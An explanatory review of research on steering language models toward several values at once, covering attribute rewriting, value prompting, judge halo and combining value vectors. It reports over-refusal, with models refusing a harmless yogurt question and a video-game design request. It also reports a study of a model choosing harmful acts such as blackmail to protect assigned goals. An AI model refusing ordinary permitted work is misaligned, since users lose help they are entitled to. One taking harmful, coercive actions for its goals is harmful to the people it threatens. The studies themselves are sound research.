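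A small change would make this a test of unseen combinations. The developer could train one model on both pairs, harmlessness with helpfulness and humour with helpfulness, and then test it on trading off harmlessness against humour. The model would have been trained on each value, but never on balancing those two.

In their other transfer test, Lee and colleagues rescored their existing answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still had the best front, but the Rewards-in-Context front collapsed. Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models, so it may have learned their quirks along with the values. Reinforcement learning can also exploit such quirks, but here its answers did better under the new reward models.

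The new scores also showed that models from every method trained on HH-RLHF refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had most of the weight. The original harmlessness reward model scored these refusals high, and the new one scored them low. A likely cause is that the original was trained on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, where refusing was often right. A question about yogurt with a high weight on harmlessness is one of the swapped pairings that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied. Random weights had put many such pairings into the language model's training, but this couldn't correct the scores of a reward model that hadn't been trained on them.

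Neither transfer test withheld a range of weights. MAESTRO can sample any weights during training, so its 11 test weights, which run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, fall within the range it was trained on.

### Weights missing from training

*One Model for All* tested a model on weights missing from its training. The model trained on two values at 11 settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and was then tested on four groups of random weights with two decimal places, such as 0.37 and 0.63. The main measure was Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the weights with the order of the resulting trade-offs. Tau is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if right and wrong orders are equally common.

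The model scored 1.0 in all four groups, both for humour with helpfulness and for harmlessness with helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context scored between 0.6 and 1.0. The reported values suggest that each group had only five weights. A model can score 1.0 by putting five well-separated weights in order, which doesn't require precise control.

No test weight was more than 0.05 from a trained one, so success on the test weights doesn't show that the model learned anything about the weights between trained ones. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) prove in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that the best model for one set of weights is also nearly the best for similar weights. If each weight differs by at most δ, the loss in weighted score is at most 2δ*R*, where *R* is the largest total score that any model can reach, counting negative scores as positive. At δ = 0.05, a model that was optimal at its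 trained weights could round every new weight to the nearest trained one and lose at most a tenth of *R*.

Kim and colleagues also point out that an evenly spaced grid of weights works poorly near 0 and 1. For a user who wants weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the nearest settings are 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the weight on the less important value, and 1 and 0, which removes it. A test of weights missing from training would be more demanding near 0 and 1, especially if training left out all weights above 0.8.

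*One Model for All* points out that extrapolation is impossible under its design, because training includes both ends of the range and every valid set of weights lies between them. A developer could leave the ends out of training.

The method in *One Model for All* also treats weights partly as target scores. Besides the weighted reward, training includes a penalty when the rescaled scores are too far from the weights. On the rescaled range, 1 is an average score and 0 is two standard deviations below average, so a low weight partly works as a request for a low score. For a model built on Qwen2.5-7B and tested at 11 weights, removing the penalty increased the number of pairs of weights in the wrong order from 1 to 12 out of 55 and reduced hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3. Training on the weighted reward alone, with a fixed set of weights, therefore gave much weaker control.

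Control was also weaker with three values. Across 11 sets of weights for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, tau was 0.83, 0.51 and 0.65 respectively, compared with 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43 for Rewards-in-Context. With three values, two weights can vary independently instead of one, which is closer to what a user of a value-conditioned model would need. The tested weights included the corners, sides and centre of the triangle of possible weights, but the paper doesn't report results for a part of the triangle withheld from training.

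MO-ODPO's main evaluation used only weights that the model could have seen in training. Gupta and colleagues rounded the training weights to one decimal place, which leaves 11 possible settings for two values, and tested the model on the same 11. According to Lee and colleagues, Panacea draws training weights from the whole range, with extra probability on the corners, where one value gets all the weight, and Conditional Language Policy, another method from 2024, draws evenly from the whole range.

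Panacea and Conditional Language Policy would still be good candidates for such a test, because both build a rule for combining values into the model's parameters. Panacea adds a trainable correction to each of many weight matrices inside the language model. For two values, the corrected matrix has the form

$$W = W_0 + A + s\,(w_1B_1 + w_2B_2)$$

where *W*<sub>0</sub> is the original matrix, *A* a correction shared by all settings, *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> one correction for each value, and *s* a learned scale. Conditional Language Policy similarly keeps some separate parameters for each value and blends them according to the weights, but trains them on many blends instead of one value at a time.

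Both methods compute the parameters for a missing set of weights from parts learned on other sets, much as an empty cell can be computed from the filled ones when effects add. The model's answers may not follow the same rule, because a language model's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Lee and colleagues found that Panacea's front was smaller than MAESTRO's when both were trained on the whole range of weights. They didn't test whether Panacea's built-in rule helps on weights left out of training.

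## Measurements of general-purpose models asked for several values at once

Most people who want an answer with particular qualities don't have a value-conditioned model, so they ask an ordinary assistant in words to be more formal or to give more weight to tradition. Several studies measure how well such models handle requests for several qualities at once. But nobody knows which combinations were in the models' training data, so formal text that is easy to read may have been common there or absent.

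Such studies therefore can't establish that any combination is unseen, so they can't measure a compositional gap, which requires separate scores for seen and unseen combinations. A failure also has more possible causes, since a model may interpret "slightly more formal" differently from the person who wrote it. But the studies can show whether changing one quality also changes another, and whether requests that go against a common correlation get worse results. They also cover newer and larger models than most tests of value conditioning, though the models all date from 2025 or earlier.

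### Rewriting a text to a chosen point

Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts and scored four qualities with fixed rules instead of a judge:

- *Reading difficulty* is a school grade, calculated as 0.39 times the words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the syllables per word, minus 15.59.
- *Formality* rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
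- *Lexical diversity* measures how long a passage runs before its words start to repeat.
- *Length* is the number of words.

The scale for each of the four qualities runs from 0 to 1 over the middle 95% of scores from 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, book chapters and television recaps. The main test used 64 texts with 32 requests each. Every request asked for changes in three qualities and left the fourth alone. The prompts used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5.

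Let *z*₀ be the original text's point, *z*\* the requested point and *ẑ* the point the model reached. The requested movement is *r* = *z*\* − *z*₀ and the actual movement is *m* = *ẑ* − *z*₀. The three measures from the first section are then

$$\text{steering error}=\lVert r-m\rVert$$

$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{|(r-m)\cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\qquad \text{orthogonality}=\frac{\big\lVert m-\frac{m\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r\big\rVert}{\lVert m\rVert}$$

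In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a "much more informal" version of a news story about a singer, with nothing else changed. The story starts at formality 0.568 and reading difficulty 0.703, and the reported errors imply a target formality of about 0.004. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers had trained for this task changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and reached formality 0.000, almost exactly the target. But reading difficulty rose to 0.970.

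The steering error is √(0.004² + 0.267²), or 0.267, and nearly all of it comes from the quality that should have stayed the same. Miscalibration is 0.004/0.564, or less than 0.01. The total movement is √(0.568² + 0.267²), or 0.628, so orthogonality is 0.267/0.628, or about 0.43.

The side effect comes from longer sentences. The rewrite joins its gossip with "and" and "like", which raised the average sentence length from 23 to 33 words and added 3.9 grades to the estimated reading level. Shorter words lowered it by 1.2 grades. Many readers would probably find the rewrite easier, so part of the side effect comes from the readability formula rather than the model.

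On the main test, Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the four levels at random. Larger models missed the requested amount by less, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Orthogonality, the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movement, barely improved with size, and the best Llama model still had a median of 0.718. At that score, a model moving broadly in the right direction is about 46 degrees off course. Moving in random directions in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.91.

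Orthogonality can be high because the model made uneven progress on the requested changes, even if it changed nothing else. Suppose a user asks for increases of 0.4 in both formality and reading difficulty, and the model raises formality by 0.4 but reading difficulty by only 0.2. Orthogonality is then 0.32, even with every other quality unchanged. Each request in the main test asked for changes to three qualities, so some of the 0.718 must come from uneven progress.

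### Reading difficulty and formality

The clearest sign of entanglement is between reading difficulty and formality. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B for a harder text without mentioning formality, the result was usually more formal as well. Median steering error was 0.404 when they asked the model to move both qualities in the same direction and 0.535, about a third higher, when they asked it to move them in opposite directions. GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also did worse on requests for opposite changes.

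Formality and ease of reading are separable in principle, but English makes them awkward to separate. In another example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for a more formal and easier version of a Reddit post about a farewell party. It replaced "i know x from high school" with a sentence about "the individual in question". Using nouns instead of pronouns made the text more formal but also lengthened the average word from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which alone adds about 7 grades of reading difficulty. After special training, the model's words averaged 1.4 syllables, and it cut its average sentence from 22.5 to 12.5 words, just enough to offset the longer words.

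Chang and colleagues also tested whether the link comes from the source texts or from the model. They took all the rewrites from an experiment with 128 attempts per request, removed the changes that the source text and the instruction could explain, and calculated how the remaining changes in different qualities correlate. Several qualities correlate positively in the source texts, but many of these correlations were negative in the remaining changes. This suggests that the model adds links of its own. It doesn't show where the model learned them, because the source texts are test material, not a sample of its training data.

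### What prompting, sampling and reinforcement learning changed

Better prompts helped models change text by the right amount but did little to reduce side effects. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best prompt gave concrete advice, such as using fewer contractions, and dropped the instruction to leave everything else unchanged. It lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality, which measures side effects, stayed high.

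Chang and colleagues got better results by having the model write several versions and keeping the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The model can therefore write texts much closer to the request than it usually does. But each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a reliable score for every quality, which is easy to get for word count but hard to get for harmlessness.

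Finally, they trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, with steering error as the penalty. This experiment used only reading difficulty and formality, and each training request changed one of them. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests about new texts.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
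| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by 60%, entirely by bringing the model's output closer to the requested level. Before training, the model returned the text unchanged for 13% of the requests, which it no longer did after training. An exact copy has no side effects, so the low orthogonality before training is partly an artefact of this copying.

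The last two rows are relevant to designing rewards for value settings. Side effects more than doubled when the reward measured only the quality the user wanted to change. When the reward measured only side effects, the model missed its targets by more than the size of the requested change.

Chang and colleagues also asked the trained model to change both qualities together, although this training had never included such requests. The next table shows average orthogonality.

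| Request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both qualities in the same direction | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Qualities in opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |

They take the disappearance of the gap as a sign that the model now controls the two qualities more independently. That may be right, but the gap closed because the model got worse at changing both qualities in the same direction, while it hardly improved at changing them in opposite directions. A model that tends to raise both qualities together can meet the first kind of request without controlling them independently, and it loses this advantage when training removes that tendency. Ideally, independent control would bring the figures for both kinds of request close to zero.

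### Two values at once, then five

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) measured 32 values in the usual sense of the word, rather than attributes such as formality and reading difficulty. The values came from two psychological theories, a list of moral duties and a list of human rights. The paper tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Qwen3-32B. For a given value, it prompted each model to answer as a person who strongly values it (+2), slightly values it (+1), slightly rejects it (−1) or strongly rejects it (−2).

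To score an answer on one value, another model, Gemma-3-27B, ranks it among five reference texts from most supportive of the value to most opposed. The reference texts already have scores between −10 and 10. After three rankings, each with different reference texts, a statistical procedure finds the score that best explains the answer's ranks. The effect of a setting is this score minus the score of the tested model's answer without any instruction.

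Kim and colleagues first set two values at once, to (+2, +2), (+2, +1), (+1, +2) and (−2, −2). For similar values, such as benevolence and universalism, the effects roughly added. Both scores rose, and swapping (+2, +1) for (+1, +2) shifted the balance between them as expected. Opposed values, such as conformity and hedonism, competed. When the prompt strongly rejected both, the two scores should have fallen together, but often one dropped sharply while the other fell only a little or even rose.

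The choice of settings may explain part of this contrast. All four combinations in the two-value test move both values in the same direction, which is easy for similar values but goes against the usual relation between opposed ones. The test doesn't include the hard request for similar values, where one is set high and the other low, as in benevolence +2 with universalism −2.

The five-value test does include such requests. Kim and colleagues assigned the levels +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 to five values in five different ways. The value at +2 largely determined the outcome. Negative settings mostly weakened a value without leading to its rejection. For example, with universalism at +2 and benevolence at −2, benevolence was close to neutral. A value could even fall when the prompt asked for more of it, as conformity did at +1 when universalism was at +2.

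Five combinations are a small sample of the 1,024 that five values at four levels allow. The format also favours a single dominant value. In a published example, the prompt describes someone who strongly values pleasure, slightly values success and power, slightly rejects independence and strongly rejects novelty. The model must then say whether this person would give a large sum to charity or keep it for a luxury. All six models shown chose the luxury, with pleasure as the main reason. A short answer about one decision can hardly reflect all five values at their set levels, and a dislike of novelty is barely relevant to this decision.

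The weakness of negative settings may have little to do with combining values, because it also appears when only one value is set. The table gives average scores for four values that Kim and colleagues set both directly and through two related values, such as caring and dependability for benevolence. "Face" means protecting one's public image.

| Value | Set directly, negative | Set directly, positive | Set through two others, negative | Set through two others, positive |
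|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | −3.3 | 6.5 | −3.7 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | 4.7 | 7.1 | −1.7 | 7.5 |
| Face | 5.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Humility | 2.5 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

Three of the four values keep a positive score even when the prompt tells the model to reject them and mentions no other value. Setting two component values instead of the value itself works about as well, and much better for rejecting conformity. The model therefore combines values with modest success, though the two components push in the same direction.

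Refusals also contribute. They were most common at −2, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to play a person who rejects the well-being of those close to them. The judge may well score a polite refusal as mildly supportive of benevolence. If so, a model that refused to reverse a value would look as if it could only weaken it.

### Predicting a choice from two separate scores

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) fitted an additive model and checked its predictions, which neither of the studies above does. They tested one language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 dilemmas that paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harmful acts. In one dilemma, the model can keep a regional hospital from closing permanently only by threatening to reveal someone's private affair. The model answers with one of two letters, and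 the researchers read the probabilities of both letters directly. The outcome *D* is the log-odds of the harmful option, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of refusing, averaged over ten versions of the prompt.

They obtained separate scores for goals and harms from other questions, which never paired a goal with a harm. One set asked which of two losses would be worse, and the other asked which of two acts would be more severe. The answers place each goal *i* on a scale of importance, *G<sub>i</sub>*, and each harm *j* on a scale of severity, *H<sub>j</sub>*. The additive prediction is

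$$D_{ij}\approx\alpha+\beta_G\,G_i-\beta_H\,H_j$$

Jaipersaud and Creager estimated the three constants from some of the dilemmas and used them to predict the rest. R² is the share of the variation between dilemmas that a prediction explains.

| Prediction | R² on withheld pairings |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | 0.234 |
| Harm severity only | 0.302 |
| Both scores, added | 0.558 |
| Both scores, with an interaction between them | 0.592 |
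| A separate effect for every goal and every harm, added | 0.810 |
| The same, with a simple interaction | 0.888 |

The additive prediction did almost as well when every dilemma with a particular goal (0.544) or harm (0.557) was withheld. Allowing an interaction between the two scores adds only 0.034, which is evidence of additivity. The fact that the figures for the single scores nearly sum to 0.558 is not, because in a full grid, where importance and severity are uncorrelated, they would do so even if there were strong interactions.

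The additive prediction leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. Giving each goal and harm its own effect instead of its score explains more than half of that, or 25.2 percentage points. This part is still additive. For example, the model may avoid a certain act in every dilemma more than the act's severity score suggests. Broad categories of harm, such as coercion or deception, explain little of this, since adjusting for them separately raised R² only to 0.590.

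Another 0.078 comes from a simple interaction in which some goals make the model more sensitive to differences between harms than other goals do. The remaining 0.112 could be noise from prompt wording, or it could be interactions too irregular for this analysis to capture.

"Withheld" means something different here than in the experiments on attribute combinations. Qwen answered all 252 dilemmas, and some of its answers were withheld only from the regression. The test therefore shows that an observer can predict much of the model's behaviour on one pairing from its behaviour on others, not that a model can learn a pairing absent from its own training.

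Whether the effects add depends on the scale, as with answer length in the theory section. If a more important goal adds 2 to the log-odds of the harmful choice, the probability of that choice rises from 2% to 12% for a severe harm that starts at log-odds of −4, but from 50% to 88% for a mild one that starts at 0. Although the effects add in log-odds, a developer who cares how often a model does harm would see an interaction between the goal's importance and the harm's severity in the same data.

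### Side effects that still add

The side effects in the rewriting and value studies are not necessarily evidence against additivity, because a side effect is different from an interaction. For example, a request to change reading difficulty could achieve three-quarters of the requested change and also move formality in the same direction by half as much as difficulty actually moved. Requests to change formality could work the same way, with difficulty as the side effect, and all these effects could still add.

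| Request (difficulty, formality) | Result | Steering error |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4, +0.4 | +0.45, +0.45 | 0.07 |
| +0.4, −0.4 | +0.15, −0.15 | 0.35 |

The second request goes much worse than the first, although there is no interaction. The gap that Chang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with additive effects, as are most of Kim and colleagues' results on five values. If universalism raises benevolence as a side effect, it will partly cancel a negative setting for benevolence. If universalism lowers conformity by more than a conformity setting of +1 raises it, conformity will fall.

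If side effects are additive, a user who knows their size can compensate for them. In the invented example, though, the user would have to request changes of +1.07 and −1.07 to get +0.4 and −0.4, and the whole scale has a length of only 1. Entanglement can therefore make a combination unattainable even when every effect is perfectly predictable.

The competition between opposed values at (−2, −2) is better evidence of an interaction, but it isn't conclusive either. Rejecting hedonism may by itself raise conformity, so the separate effects of the two settings on conformity could add up to nearly zero without any interaction. Kim and colleagues could test this by scoring both values after setting each one alone. They already have answers for the single settings, so the test would mostly require more scoring. Scores for different values are not strictly comparable, since a 5 for benevolence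 and a 5 for conformity come from separate sets of reference texts, but the test would compare each value only with itself.

### How much the scoring could contribute

An automatic judge's scores can show entanglement between values that isn't in the answers. Researchers who study exam marking call one form of this *halo*, in which a marker's overall impression of a text affects each score. If a warm, generous answer makes a judge raise its scores for both benevolence and universalism, the two values will seem to move together even if the answer expresses only one.

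In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 2,377 school essays and found that asking for each sub-score in a separate call cut halo by half. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also treats scoring one criterion at a time as the standard procedure for this reason. Kim and colleagues' judge already ranks answers on one value at a time, but some halo probably remains.

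A halo effect could help explain why similar values rose together and why setting universalism to +2 raised benevolence. It doesn't explain well why opposed values competed, because a good general impression would raise both scores. That competition could instead arise if the judge associates pleasure-seeking with rebellion and so ranks a hedonistic answer low on conformity, whatever the answer says about rules.

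Random errors by a judge are less of a problem here because they tend to hide side effects rather than create them, though they can hide a lot. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's absolute scores were too coarse to detect shifts in emphasis, so they switched to comparing pairs of answers.

Ranking has a similar advantage in *VALUEFLOW*. When several models rated the same texts directly, 48% of the texts got a positive score from one model and a negative score from another. With rankings, the figure was 29%. That is still high, because the study's finding that some negative settings fail to make a value's score negative depends on the sign of the score.

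Neither the rewriting results nor the additivity test depends on a judge's scores. Chang and colleagues used formulas, so a general impression of a text can't affect their scores, but the same words can affect two scores at once, as when long nouns raise both formality and reading difficulty. A judge wouldn't necessarily be better. When they had Llama-3.1-8B compare originals with rewrites, it agreed with the formulas in 73% of cases on which was harder to read, and in 73% on which was more formal. For the additivity test, Jaipersaud and Creager read probabilities directly, so a judge's general impression can't explain the additive pattern. However, their importance and severity scores come from the same model as the decisions, so the model's quirks about wording could affect both.

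Kim and colleagues compared their method with people, who agreed with it on 85.3% of pairs of texts. But the people judged one value at a time, so their agreement doesn't show whether the judge's errors on two values are correlated. A direct check would have people score the steered answers on both values. Different people should score each value because human raters also show halo, meaning that their impression of one quality affects their scores on others. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that language models show more halo than trained humans.

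## Tests of combining separately learned value vectors

A developer can also train for each value separately and combine the results afterwards. One training run produces a change that makes a model more helpful, another produces one that makes it more harmless, and the user chooses how much of each to apply. Every mixed setting is unseen, because no training run used two settings together. As in the two-by-two grid from the theory section, the separate runs are enough to predict the combinations only if the effects add.

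The user chooses a *strength* for each value, which sets how hard to push the model in that direction. A strength of 1 doesn't correspond to any particular score, so a strength is not a target score. Strengths also don't have to sum to 1, unlike preference weights.

Although the settings are separate, the answers used to learn about helpfulness also differ in harmlessness, so a correlation between the two in the data can still affect what each run learns.

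### Adding parameter changes

Let *θ*₀ be the parameters of the original model and *θ<sub>i</sub>* its parameters after further training on value *i* alone. The difference τ<sub>i</sub> = *θ<sub>i</sub>* − *θ*₀ is a very long list of numbers, called a value vector. With strengths *s<sub>i</sub>*, the combined model is

$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_i s_i\,\tau_i$$

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues applied this idea to reward models in *Rewarded Soups* (2023). They trained one language model per reward by reinforcement learning and averaged the models' parameters, using strengths that sum to 1. In the comparison described earlier, Lee and colleagues got a smaller Pareto front from this method than from MAESTRO, which trains on the mixtures directly.

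A standard approximation shows when such sums should work. Let *r* be the model's average score on one value, *g* the gradient of *r* at *θ*₀, and *H* the matrix of its second derivatives. For two value vectors,

$$r(\theta)\approx r(\theta_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(s_i\,g\cdot\tau_i+\tfrac12 s_i^2\,\tau_i^{\top}H\tau_i\Big)+s_1s_2\,\tau_1^{\top}H\tau_2$$

Each term in the sum depends on only one strength, so those effects add, even if they aren't proportional to strength. The last term, the interaction, shrinks faster than the linear terms as the strengths fall, so small changes should combine more predictably than large ones. If *r* measures harmlessness and τ₁ is the helpfulness vector, *g* · τ₁ is the side effect of helpfulness on harmlessness, and it is one of the terms that add.

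### Preference vectors

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* makes each value's vector from two trained models. The researchers first taught a base model to follow instructions. For helpfulness, they then trained one copy to prefer the more helpful answer in each PKU-SafeRLHF pair, and another copy on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They subtracted the second copy's parameters from the first's to get the helpfulness vector. They made the harmlessness vector the same way.

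Subtraction cancels whatever both copies learned, such as the general style of the dataset. It also makes the vector longer. If the two copies moved equally far in opposite directions, a strength of 0.5 would reproduce the helpful copy, and the default strength of 1 would go twice as far.

The next table compares this default with a version of Rewarded Soups that gave each value a strength of 0.5. Reward models scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

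| Language model | Helpfulness, Rewarded Soups | Helpfulness, preference vectors | Harmlessness, Rewarded Soups | Harmlessness, preference vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 1.39 | 4.76 | 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.81 | 2.00 | 5.57 | 3.25 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.81 | 1.34 | 2.90 | 2.47 |

Preference vectors give more helpful but less harmless answers than Rewarded Soups on all three models. The table reports each method at only one setting, so it can't show which has the better Pareto front. On ordinary factual questions, the 8-billion-parameter model refused less with preference vectors, with an average refusal score of 0.10 against 0.19 for Rewarded Soups. The reward models were trained on the same dataset as the vectors and may share its gaps, but volunteers who ranked the answers without knowing which model wrote them gave a similar result. Preference vectors won 78% of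 their comparisons on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness, while Rewarded Soups won 38% and 59%.

### A full grid of strengths

The paper also varies both strengths on Llama-3.1-8B, using −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for each. A negative strength pushes the model away from the value. Of the 25 combinations, the 16 with both strengths nonzero are unseen. They include helpfulness 1 with harmlessness −1, the very helpful but harmful combination that is missing from much training data. However, PKU-SafeRLHF contains such answers, so the model may have learned from similar text.

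According to the paper, scores change fairly smoothly across the grid, and each strength mostly moves its own value in the intended direction. A finer grid, from 0.5 to 1.5, shows mild trade-offs. Smooth changes make a control easier to use, but they don't establish additivity, since an interaction can also be smooth. A direct test of additivity would be to predict the sixteen mixed combinations from the other nine and report the errors.

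The paper's data allow a small test of whether the vectors' effects add. The researchers made two more vectors for Llama-3.2-3B, one for emotionally supportive counselling and one for AI-likeness, meaning that the model presents itself as an AI system. They added these separately and then together to a model that already had the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors. If the effects add, the score with both new vectors should equal the sum of the two separate scores minus the score with neither.

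| Measured value | Starting score | With counselling | With AI-likeness | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.39 | 1.04 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 1.61 |
| Harmlessness | 3.59 | 2.91 | 3.46 | 2.79 | 3.16 |
| Counselling | −1.92 | 6.49 | −3.70 | 4.72 | 4.73 |
| AI-likeness | 0.68 | 0.12 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 2.58 |

The prediction for counselling is almost exact, even though the AI-likeness vector alone lowers that score by 1.77. The other three scores are higher than predicted. The error for helpfulness, 0.53, is almost half of the gain from the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors together. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the errors could be noise. The results suggest that additivity is a useful but unreliable first guess here.

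An average can also hide changes in particular answers. One prompt asks how to design the escape in a video game about robbing a convenience store. With the harmlessness vector alone, the model responds that a real escape would fail but still suggests a game with hidden pathways. With the helpfulness vector added, it refuses to design any game that involves cruelty, even simulated. Adding the helpfulness vector made this answer less helpful, though this is only one example.

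### How much the vectors overlap

The cosine between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The cosine between the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors is between 0.34 and 0.40 on the three models, while two random vectors with the same number of dimensions would have a cosine very close to 0. Repeating the training with different random seeds gives nearly the same vectors, so the overlap isn't due to the choice of seed.

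The paper attributes the small trade-off between the two values to this overlap. If the overlap reflects something that improves both values, it would help when both strengths are positive. But it would probably make it harder to raise one value while lowering the other, since increasing helpfulness would partly undo a reduction in harmlessness.

To measure interference among more vectors, the researchers compared the main directions of change inside the model's largest parameter updates. The measure rises from 0.41 for two vectors to 1.08 or 1.16 for three and 2.33 for four, mostly because the number of pairs grows from one to three to six. Interference per pair stays between 0.36 and 0.41. A model with ten values would have 45 pairs, so moderate overlap within each pair could still become a serious problem.

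The paper also uses CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, to check for damage to general ability. Scores did not drop much when both strengths were moderate, up to about 1.5. The researchers raised the two strengths together, so the test did not measure ability at opposite strengths.

### Multi-Value Alignment

Preference vectors overlap because nothing in their training discourages it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, added a penalty intended to make the vectors statistically independent. They measured dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For *m* paired samples from two variables, its estimate is

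$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH)$$

Here *K* holds the similarity between each pair of samples on the first variable, *L* holds the same for the second, and *H* (not the *H* above) is a matrix that subtracts averages. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of the product. HSIC is large when samples that are similar on the first variable also tend to be similar on the second.

HSIC can detect a dependence that the cosine misses. Suppose two vectors change the same four parameters by (2, −2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Their cosine is 0, but the second vector is 1 where the first is nonzero and −1 where the first is 0. If each parameter counts as one sample, HSIC is above zero. Xu and colleagues don't state how they divide a value vector into samples, so it is harder to know exactly what their penalty discourages.

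They train the vectors one after another, using direct preference optimization. The first vector has no penalty. Each later one minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta_0+\tau_i;\,D_i)+\alpha\sum_{j<i}\text{HSIC}(\tau_i,\tau_j)$$

where *D<sub>i</sub>* is the preference data for value *i* and α is the weight on the penalty. A developer can therefore add a value without retraining the earlier ones. The first value can use whatever parameters suit it, though, while later values have to work around it. Training in the reverse order would show how much this matters.

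Xu and colleagues also let each strength range from 0 to 1 without requiring the strengths to sum to 1, so both value vectors can apply in full. They call this extrapolation, although no single strength exceeds the one used in training. If two vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, mixing them at strengths of 0.5 each gives a change of length 0.71, while adding both in full gives one of length 1.41.

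### Results with and without the penalty

Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF and on 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails. On both datasets, their method's Pareto front lay further out than those of Rewarded Soups and three other methods based on direct preference optimization. GPT-4 also chose their method's answers in most comparisons. When they added honesty as a third value, their front was better than Rewarded Soups' in most places.

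They then removed parts of the method on HH-RLHF:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| No penalty, strengths sum to 1 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| No penalty, free strengths | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Penalty, strengths sum to 1 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Penalty, free strengths | 1.66 | 0.61 |

The penalty makes a much larger difference than free strengths do. Free strengths add only 0.10 to helpfulness with the penalty, compared with 0.80 without it. The table has one mixture per version and doesn't give its strengths, so some of the differences may come from where each mixture lies on its front.

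The size of the penalty hardly mattered. The fronts for α = 1, 10 and 50 were close together, perhaps because α = 1 already removes most of the dependence. A simpler penalty on the cosine also improved on the original model, though less than HSIC did. Xu and colleagues found that the penalised vectors lie closer together. They suggest that this means smaller changes to the original model, and that the effects of smaller changes should add better. Small size alone can't explain the gain, because the version with free strengths and no penalty could have used lower strengths.

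Part of the gain in all versions may have little to do with values. LLaMA-2-7B had not learned to act as an assistant. When asked who the dumbest people in the world are, it returned a list of similar questions. Both value vectors probably made it answer questions, which would raise its helpfulness score whatever its values.

The penalty also can't supply the judgements that HH-RLHF lacks, such as which of two answers to a provocative prompt is more helpful.

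### Does independence prevent conflict?

Xu and colleagues begin their case for the penalty by multiplying the gradient of the loss on one value by the gradient of the loss on another and treating a large product as interference. But a large positive product means the gradients agree, because when training takes a small step to reduce one loss, the other falls by about the step size times the product. This is why Meta-MCTG, the rehearsal procedure described earlier, favours a large positive product.

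Two gradients conflict only when their dot product is negative. The gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 1) have a dot product of −5, so a gradient descent step of 0.01 on the first loss raises the second by 0.05. With (3, 1) and (2, 1), the dot product is 7, and the same step lowers the second loss by 0.07.

This mistake weakens the motivation for the penalty, but it doesn't invalidate the experiments, because training doesn't use the gradient product. HSIC penalises dependence whether it is helpful or harmful.

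Changing separate parameters also doesn't guarantee separate effects on behaviour. Suppose harmlessness rises by 1 for each unit of one parameter and falls by 0.5 for each unit of another. A harmlessness vector that raises only the first parameter and a helpfulness vector that raises only the second have a cosine of 0, yet the helpfulness vector still makes the model less harmless. This side effect depends on how harmlessness responds to the second parameter, not on the angle between the vectors.

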